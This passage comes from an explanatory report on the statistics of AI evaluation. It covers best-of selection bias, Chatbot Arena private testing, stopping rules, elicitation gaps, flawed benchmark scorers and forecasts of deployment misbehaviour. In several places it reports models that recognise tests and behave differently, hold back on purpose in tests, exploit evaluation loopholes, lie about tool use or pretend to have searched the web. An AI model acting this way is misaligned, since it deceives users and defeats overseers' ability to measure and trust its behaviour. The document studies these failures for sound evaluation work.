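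Selecting the best score inflates it much more when the test set is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. When every round reused the same 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. More cautious rules for accepting rewrites did not reliably produce better final systems, so these results support fresh testing more for reporting gains honestly than for increasing them.

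### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders can apply these corrections only if they know how many variants the developer tried. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that outsiders often did not know this number for Chatbot Arena, then the most influential ranking of language models. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there without having to publish all the scores. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for vision models.

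To show the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing more variants raised the best rating considerably, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. Its text reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, while a summary reports about 100 points for ten.

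LMArena, which ran the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimated that the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in after release. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants.

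Estimates of the gain from luck alone support LMArena's position. The identical copies' ratings had margins of roughly ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point gap between them is unsurprising. At that precision, the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average, and the best of 27 about 22. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error would be about 6 points and the best of 50 would gain about 14, close to LMArena's figure of 11. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in voters' preferences between the variants.

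But new votes correct only for luck, so a variant that appeals to Arena voters will keep its high rating whether or not it is better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and does not represent the live site. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main point, that companies could discard low scores without making them public. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

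The site has since changed some of its rules. Under its 2025 policy, developers can withdraw an unreleased variant before its rating stabilizes, but the site marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive (LMArena, 2025). Under the 2026 policy, issued under the site's new name, there is also a rule that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun (Arena, 2026).

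### Stopping when the score looks good

An evaluator can also inflate a single system's score by watching the results and choosing when to stop. If the true success rate p is 30%, a team that always stops at its first success will report 52% on average, and one that always stops at its third will report 38% on average. If a team using the third-success rule stops after 10 trials, the unbiased estimate of p is 2/9, or 22%.

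Confidence intervals have the same problem because their coverage assumes that the results did not influence the number of trials. Suppose an evaluator runs trials in large batches of equal size and, after each batch, calculates an ordinary 95% interval from all the trials so far. The chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 14% with five batches and 19% with ten. If the evaluator stops as soon as the interval lies entirely above some target, a system that exactly meets the target has about a 7% chance of appearing to beat it within five batches, compared with 2.5% for a single interval calculated after a fixed number of trials.

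Frequentists can fix the number of trials in advance or use a test that allows continuous checking. Hu and Tang describe one that works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, bets half the current stake on each item where the old and new versions disagree, and accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. The guarantee fails if the evaluator first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the same items.

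Bayesians answer that the stopping rule makes no difference to the posterior. If systems' success rates really follow a uniform prior, those that score 3 successes in 10 trials have an average success rate of 1/3, whatever made their testers stop. Bayesians can make the same argument about picking the best of several configurations.

This defence depends on the prior. With a separate uniform prior for each of the engineer's twelve configurations, the forecast for the one with 17 successes is 18/22, or 82%, which is still 12 points too high. A prior that reflects how similar the configurations are would lower the forecast to about 70%. Estimating that similarity requires the other configurations' scores, so outsiders have to guess it if the developer publishes only the best score.

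### Scores that are too low

Selecting the best score makes the result too high, but weak prompts, missing tools and small budgets make scores too low. Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a system can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can never know elicitation is complete, so a test can establish a lower bound on a capability but not an upper bound. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software vulnerabilities in one benchmark. With new scaffolding from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

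This elicitation gap varies widely. On The Last Ones, a larger token budget raised the success rate from zero to 3 in 10, whereas switching scaffolds changed DeepSWE-preview's score on software problems by only three points.

With few trials, an observed score is not a reliable lower bound on the model's success rate. Three successes in ten show that the model can do the task under those conditions, but its true success rate could be below 30%, since the Wilson interval goes down to 11%. Elicitation can also introduce selection bias. An evaluator who tries twelve prompts and reports the best score may overstate how well that prompt works and still miss a much better one. The remedy is again to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure its score on another.

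Barnett and Thiergart go further and claim that a failed test is not strong evidence that a capability is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability. If the test would reveal it 80% of the time when present, failure lowers that probability to 17%. If the test would reveal it only 5% of the time, failure lowers the probability to 49%. Evaluators seldom know how likely their test is to reveal a capability.

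Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this problem by placing dangers on a scale of severity and taking the most severe one that the tests detect as the estimate. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that the estimate falls short of the true level by more than d is

e^(−rd),

where r is the sensitivity of the tests. With r = 0.5, the average shortfall is about two levels, and a model that has passed a danger threshold by one level has only a 39% chance of being caught. Like the engineer's winning score, this estimate is a maximum, but it errs in the opposite direction. The model assumes that tests can miss a danger but never report one that does not exist, so there are no lucky high results to select.

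### Usefulness and danger

For a company deciding whether a system is useful, selecting the best score usually causes a larger error than incomplete elicitation. The company will run one fixed configuration, often chosen because it scored best, and its staff are unlikely to get better performance from the system than the developer did. Incomplete elicitation can matter more if the company plans to spend months adapting the system to its own work, because a quick general test may then lead it to reject a good product.

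Incomplete elicitation usually matters more than selecting the best score when an evaluation is meant to assess danger. Attackers can try other prompts, build better tools and spend more than the evaluator did. They can also retry, and at a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators assessing misuse must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, although they need to consider only capabilities that humans can draw out of a model. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human had found, or deliberately do badly in tests.

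Selecting the best score can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests twelve safeguards against 20 attacks each, and every safeguard has a true rate of letting through 30% of attacks. The one with the best score will, on average, let through only 14% in testing. If the testers' attacks are also weaker than real ones, the score will understate the real rate even more.

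## When test conditions differ from deployment

Even a fresh, well-elicited test can misjudge a system's success rate in deployment, because users bring different tasks and work under different conditions. Suppose that a share v_j of the test's trials are tasks of type j, on which the system succeeds with probability p_j. In deployment, the share is w_j and the success probability is q_j. The deployment rate minus the test rate is then

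Σ (w_j − v_j)p_j + Σ w_j(q_j − p_j).

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of tasks. The second is the effect of anything that changes the result on the same type of task, such as scoring, tools, users or the system's own behaviour.

Suppose half of the test tasks are easy and half are hard, and the system succeeds on 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a score of 30%. If 80% of users' tasks are easy, the new mix alone raises the rate to 42%. If real conditions also cut success to 30% on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones, the deployment rate is 25%. The test score is close to this rate only because the easier mix adds 12 points and the harder conditions subtract 17. If users later brought easy and hard tasks in equal numbers, as in the test, the deployment rate would fall to 17.5%.

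### A different mix of tasks

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts deliberately differ from ordinary use because they come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.1 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.6% of its answers to them. In production, the rate was 53 per 100,000 answers, about 125 times lower. The test rate didn't predict the direction of change in production either. With the next model, GPT-5.2, the test rate fell to 3.9% while the production rate rose to 89 per 100,000.

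Williams and colleagues checked how often the rate on Challenging Prompts moved in the same direction as the production rate. Across three successive releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the two rates moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the other six involved extremist content, where the rate on Challenging Prompts stayed at zero.

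The researchers' own method, deployment simulation, takes a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next answer. An automated grader then checks the answers for misbehaviour, and the rate it finds is the forecast. This forecast had the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases. It differed in direction from that of Challenging Prompts in five cases and was right each time, but five disagreements are too few to be conclusive (McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06), and three of them are the extremism cases.

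Deployment simulation can also measure how much an outdated mix of conversations reduces forecast accuracy. Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error in the forecast rates grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 64% of cases, forecasts from the old conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, so an old sample of real use is useful when nothing better is available.

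The mix of tasks matters more when a system performs unevenly. Bengio and colleagues describe current systems as "jagged", able to answer expert-level science questions but liable to fail at counting objects in an image or recovering from simple errors in a long workflow. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare an average score to knowing that a high jumper cleared 85% of attempts without knowing how high the bar was. They think a weaker system that fails in predictable places can be easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. They propose measuring a system's level on 18 capabilities, such as working memory, and asking workers how important each one is to their job. The resulting suitability scores are relative, so they can help a company choose which tasks to try first but do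 not give a success rate for any task.

### Scorers that accept or reject the wrong answers

An automatic scorer makes mistakes of its own. If a system truly succeeds with probability q, and the scorer rejects a share r of the good results and accepts a share a of the bad ones, the test measures

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a.

With q = 30%, r = 10% and a = 20%, the system scores 41% on average.

SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as correct if it passes tests that mostly come from the original human fix. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description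 never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, so a system that failed all of these and solved the rest would score 84%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because it excluded any problem whose tests were so lenient that o3 always passed them.

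Scores can also be too high because of contamination, when a model has seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, it drew on the software's release notes in its written reasoning to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, and each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. A model gets no such help with a new problem in a company's private code. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds, so it is unclear whether SWE-bench Verified scores are too high or too low overall.

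OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34%). Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little. The engineers chose tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

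These figures imply that at least 8 to 14 points of the best model's 80.3% came from tasks that reviewers judged broken, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes may be good solutions that happened to satisfy an overly strict test, and others may be incomplete fixes that passed a weak test.

Code that passes a fair test may still not be good enough to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real software issues and passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed some of the passing code and found that none of it was ready to merge into the project as it stood.

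In a later, larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects whether they would merge 296 code changes written by five AI models. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's problems; 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which changes were human-written. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 points below the test pass rate on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before it. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

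The 68% is an estimate from a small sample, 32 acceptances in 47, and its Wilson interval is 54% to 80%. A model with an unadjusted acceptance rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted rate from 43% to 63%. METR's standard error omits this uncertainty, but the gap is large enough to remain when it is included.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. They looked at failing changes for 27 problems and found an acceptable change for only one of the problems. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that many tests are unfair. A change that fails an unfair test can also have real faults, and OpenAI had selected problems on which a strong model struggled.

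METR does not claim that the gap reflects a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a review. Better prompting might also prevent many complaints about style. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. The right scorer also depends on the user. Someone who needs a working script for one afternoon may not care about a project's coding standards, although the maintainers also rejected changes that failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

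### Different users and tools

A coding benchmark measures what a system does alone, but an employer may want to know how much faster its developers work with the system's help. The best models of early 2025 could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR tested how much such models helped 16 developers on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but it lengthened them by 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

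In a February follow-up, METR (2026) instead estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers returning from the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for new recruits (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR believes AI was probably speeding up developers by late 2025, but warns that the developers and tasks missing from the follow-up may be the ones that benefit most from AI. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster reflects both better tools and a different mix of developers and tasks, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

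Results also differ between workplaces. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 96 Google engineers in which AI tools made engineers about 21% faster on a complex task, though the confidence interval was wide. These tools saved time even though they were older than those in METR's first trial. The engineers, code and task also differed between the two trials, and Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming the result carries over to other tools or later years.

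Asking users how much a system helps them is cheaper than running a trial but less reliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent believed AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects that they were thinking of the earlier trial, in which developers misjudged how much AI helped them.

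The software around a model can affect a forecast's accuracy as much as its users can. Deployment simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was about "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the production rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own production conversations in the test setup. Because the conversations now matched production, any remaining error had to come from the setup. They concluded that the setup caused most of their largest errors, and that with a perfect copy of the production environment, no forecast would have missed by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the answers, which they have since corrected.

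Copying the environment is harder for agents, whose tools read and change files, databases and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had all of them. This is good evidence of realism, but a simulation that looks real can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

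An agent may also change after the test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that the system stays the same after testing. Agents that remember past sessions, choose their own sources or delegate work to other agents weaken all eight. An agent with memory can behave differently from one week to the next even if nobody updates it, so its score can go out of date.

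### Systems that recognise a test

If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test partly measures that special behaviour. Let t be the share of test runs in which the system recognises the test, m_T its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m_D its rate when it believes that the situation is real. The test then measures

t·m_T + (1 − t)·m_D.

Suppose the system misbehaves in 5% of real situations and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of the test runs, the measured rate is 0.05%, a hundredth of the real rate. If it recognises 27%, the measured rate is 3.65%, much closer to the real 5%.

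Both of these shares match measurements of GPT-5.2, depending on what counts as recognition. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model complete records and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional evaluations and for 5.4% of real conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the false positives were conversations in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

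This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched its written reasoning, where the model stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0.018% of production conversations. These figures could be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

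The study provides only indirect evidence that recognizing a test changed what GPT-5.2 did. Monitoring models read its reasoning and judged that remarks about testing influenced its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployments. Nobody repeated the runs with the cues removed, so the size of the effect on the scores is unknown. The model never stated that it was taking an alignment evaluation during coding and mathematics tests, so recognition is a greater worry for safety results than for measures of skill.

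Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that finds a shortcut to the scorer's answer can look more capable than it is, while one that holds back during a test can look less capable or less dangerous than it is.

One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. In deployment simulation, all measured recognition rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

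### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with what happened after release. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, starting from users' conversations with GPT-5.2. They then ran the same graders on a sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The table gives eight of the 20 results, including the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 answers.

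| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
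| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the production rate, which is impressive for events that occur a few times in 100,000 answers. The method also correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But the other five forecasts were all too low by more than a factor of two, and forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for safety than ones that are too high.

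A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did almost as well. Its predictions would have been within a factor of two for 13 of the 20 behaviours. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and production rates across three releases, on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. Most of the correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

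The researchers' main hypothesis, registered in advance, was that the simulation would assign a higher probability to the observed counts than the old rates did. It did so for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average. The simulation beat the old rate on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the nine that changed less. Before release, however, a developer does not know which behaviours will change.

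The timing also weakens the result. The team registered its first forecasts in early March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before release, and they did not clearly beat either the old rates or estimates based on Challenging Prompts. The final set did better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes, so it does not count this as a confirmed prediction.

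The forecast can match the outcome even if the graders are wrong, because a grader that overlooks some form of deception will overlook it both before and after release. The conversations also excluded business customers, coding agents, anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and any conversation with an attached file. Even so, the results are direct evidence that tests built from real use can predict many deployment rates to within a factor of two, at least for chat and for a model similar to the one before it. OpenAI reports that it has already used the method to inform decisions about safeguards and deployment.

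The failure rate after release is also hard to measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that companies testing automated cars in California had to file on "disengagements", when the automated system stops driving. Companies choose their own cars and routes, so a low count may just mean easy roads. The American register of crashes involving automated vehicles does not record how far the vehicles drove. Reports of AI failures can mislead in the same way if they leave out how much a model was used. A model with 300 reported failures in a million uses is more reliable than one with 100 in 100,000, but someone who sees only the counts would conclude the opposite.

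Lin and colleagues point out that the company running a system usually has the best data on its use but also has an interest in the result. OpenAI could avoid the problem of missing totals by grading a random sample of its own traffic, which no outsider can do. Independent evaluators must rely on public collections such as WildChat, and they usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the grader in the WildChat tests, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

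## Calculating a deployment forecast

To forecast performance in deployment, an evaluator can start from the test results, correct them for known differences between the test and deployment, and widen the uncertainty to allow for unknown ones. For example, a system might succeed on 9 of 10 easy tasks and 3 of 10 hard ones, for an overall score of 60%. A company plans to use it mostly for hard tasks and wants to know how often it will succeed.

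### Reweighting by the task mix

If w_j is the share of use that falls on tasks of type j, and p̂_j is the test score on that type, the reweighted forecast is

q̂ = Σ w_j p̂_j.

If four fifths of the company's tasks are hard, the forecast is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%, or 42%. Its standard error is

√(Σ w_j² p̂_j(1 − p̂_j)/n_j),

where n_j is the number of trials on type j. This comes to 11.7 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for the original score, because the forecast now depends mainly on ten hard trials. With uniform priors on both success rates, the forecast is 43%, with a 95% credible interval of about 25% to 66%. An evaluator who knew the mix in advance could have run 3 easy trials and 17 hard ones, which would have reduced the standard error to about 9.5 points.

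Reweighting assumes that the system succeeds as often on each type of task in deployment as it did in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds the same assumption into its deployment-weighted scores. It also requires every type of task in deployment to appear in the test. If a tenth of the company's tasks were of a type missing from the test, the forecast could be anywhere from 38% to 48% before allowing for any other error.

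Broad types make the first assumption less plausible. Even within one narrow category, two users' requests can differ a great deal, as Angell and colleagues found with reworded requests. The mix of easy and hard requests also affects the average score. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of a set of science questions correctly. If the 699 hardest questions each appeared 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, although it would be no worse at any individual question.

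The weights are often guesses. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives 70% of the weight to two mathematics benchmarks, calls the result illustrative and reports how it changes under other weights. Many benchmarks weight all tasks equally, which is also a choice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that BIG-bench averages 204 tasks, many deliberately rare, so its average is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use.

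Even a survey of users can give different weights depending on the question. In a survey of 410 employees by Prunty and colleagues, checking work ranked as more important than using a computer, but computer use took more hours per week (15.7 against 10.2). Hours might be better weights for forecasting time saved, while the number of requests might be better for forecasting how many requests will succeed. In the company's case, the forecast is 48% if 70% of the tasks are hard and 36% if 90% are.

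### Correcting the scorer

A person could check 20 results by hand, but larger tests often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs. If people also grade a random sample of those outputs, the evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 outputs, and people also grade 100 of them. The people accept 40 of the 100. The judge accepts 36 of those 40 and 12 of the 60 that the people rejected, for a total of 48. The judge also accepts half of the other 900 outputs. Its overall score of about 50% is too high, and the human score of 40% is based on only 100 outputs.

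Prediction-powered inference combines the two. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs) + average of (human grade − λ × judge's grade) on the labelled ones.

The second part removes the judge's average error. With λ = 1, the estimate is 50% + (40% − 48%) = 42%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without assumptions about how the judge works.

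The standard error depends on λ. It is 4.9 points at λ = 0, where the method ignores the judge, and 4.3 points at λ = 1. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) refines the method by choosing λ from the data. Here the best value is about 0.61, and the estimate becomes 41% with a standard error of 3.7 points.

Arawjo recommends planning such a study with a formula for the effective number of human labels,

L / [1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)],

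where L is the number of labels, N is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.47, so 100 labels are worth about 174. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about one and a half. Below 0.2, the judge is not worth using.

A judge's scores can need correction even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. In a synthetic example, Arawjo compared two versions of a writing assistant on 60 practice interviews. The judge's bias towards long answers almost exactly cancelled the second version's true advantage of 1.5 points out of 25. The uncorrected difference was −0.08 points (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98), even though the judge's agreement with human graders was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected difference was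 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32).

The evalstats minimum of 15 also applies to the human labels for each system, though Arawjo advises collecting 30. Evaluators should not use the same labels to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would appear more accurate on them than on other outputs. If the judge matches every label in a small sample, the method treats it as perfect, which repeats the plug-in mistake. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs, one the judge wrongly accepts and one it wrongly rejects.

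An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, uses the judge's error rates directly. If the judge rejects a share r of good outputs and accepts a share a of bad ones, then

true success rate = (judge's score − a) / (1 − r − a).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this by solving the equation for a misclassified score. In the example, r is 10% and a is 20%, so the estimate is (0.50 − 0.20)/0.70, or 43%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which outputs to label.

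The estimator is unreliable when the judge is weak or there are few labels. A denominator of 0.7 multiplies errors in the judge's score by 1.4, and one of 0.2 multiplies them by five. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried the correction on a film collection where one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

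Using one system's labels to correct another's score is also risky, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If the judge accepts 30% of a second system's bad outputs but the evaluator assumes the first system's 20%, the corrected success rate is 49% when the true rate is 40%. The same problem arises between task types. If the judge is more lenient on hard tasks, the evaluator should correct the easy and hard scores separately before reweighting them.

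### Allowing for unmeasured differences

After these corrections, the success rate in use may still differ from the forecast because of users, tools or conditions that the test did not include. The size and direction of this shift are unknown, but a forecaster can treat it as a random quantity with mean zero and standard deviation s. If it is independent of the sampling error, the forecast's total standard error is

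√(p(1 − p)/n + s²).

With s = 10 points and p = 0.5, the total falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

| Test trials | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 18.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 11.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 10.0 points |

The company's forecast of 42% has a total error of about 15 points, which combines a sampling error of 11.7 points with a shift of 10 points.

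The best basis for s is a record of past gaps between forecasts and results. For example, if five earlier products performed at −20, −10, −5, 0 and +10 points relative to their forecasts, the gaps average −5 points and have a standard deviation of 11.2. If sampling error contributed 5 points to each gap, the shift itself has a standard deviation of √(11.2² − 5²), or 10 points. Five gaps are also a small sample. If gaps are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 7 to 32 points, and the average of −5 could easily be due to chance.

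When a gap has a known direction, the forecaster should shift the forecast as well as widen it. METR's maintainers, for instance, accepted code at a rate 24 points below the automated test score. A forecaster who expects a similar gap should subtract that gap from the score and use s only for the uncertainty about its size.

Few organisations have published such records, so a forecaster may have to look at how well one test predicts another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' benchmark scores from a few of their other scores and older models' results. For the eight models in one table, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known score, and 0.5 to 4 points with ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median of 6 to 12 points implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 to 18 points. Real use may differ from a benchmark more than benchmarks differ from one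 another, so a forecaster with a single benchmark score would find it hard to defend an s much below 10 points.

A shift measured in percentage points makes no sense for rare events, because a failure rate of 2% cannot fall by 10 points. The forecaster can apply the shift to the log-odds instead. Ten points at 42% is about 0.41 in log-odds, which would lower a 2% rate to 1.3% or raise it to 3.0%. Even this range may be too narrow for rare misbehaviour. It implies errors of more than a factor of two about 9% of the time, but OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had errors that large in 5 of 20 cases.

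Even if s is mostly guesswork, a value of 10 points is easier to defend than leaving s out, which amounts to setting it at zero. A forecaster with no relevant record can calculate the forecast for several values of s and show how much the result changes.

### Updating during a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the developer releases the system to a few users first and learns from their results. The beta prior from earlier sections can represent the forecast, but the test trials should count for less than the same number of deployment trials. For a forecast with mean q and variance v, the equivalent number of deployment trials is

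q(1 − q)/v − 1.

The parameters of a beta distribution with a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 15 points sum to about ten, so the prior is Beta(4.2, 5.8). The 20 test trials therefore provide about as much information about deployment performance as ten deployment trials would.

The shift also limits how informative any test can be. If s is 10 points, even an infinite number of test trials with a score of 42% would be only as informative as about 23 deployment trials (0.42 × 0.58/0.01 − 1).

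Suppose 5 of the first 20 uses succeed, and then 28 of the next 100. The table shows how the forecast changes and compares it with forecasts based on a test of 1,000 trials on the company's own mix of tasks.

| Deployment results so far | 20 test trials, discounted | 1,000 test trials, discounted | 1,000 test trials at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 of 20 | 31% | 34% | 42% |
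| 33 of 120 | 29% | 30% | 40% |

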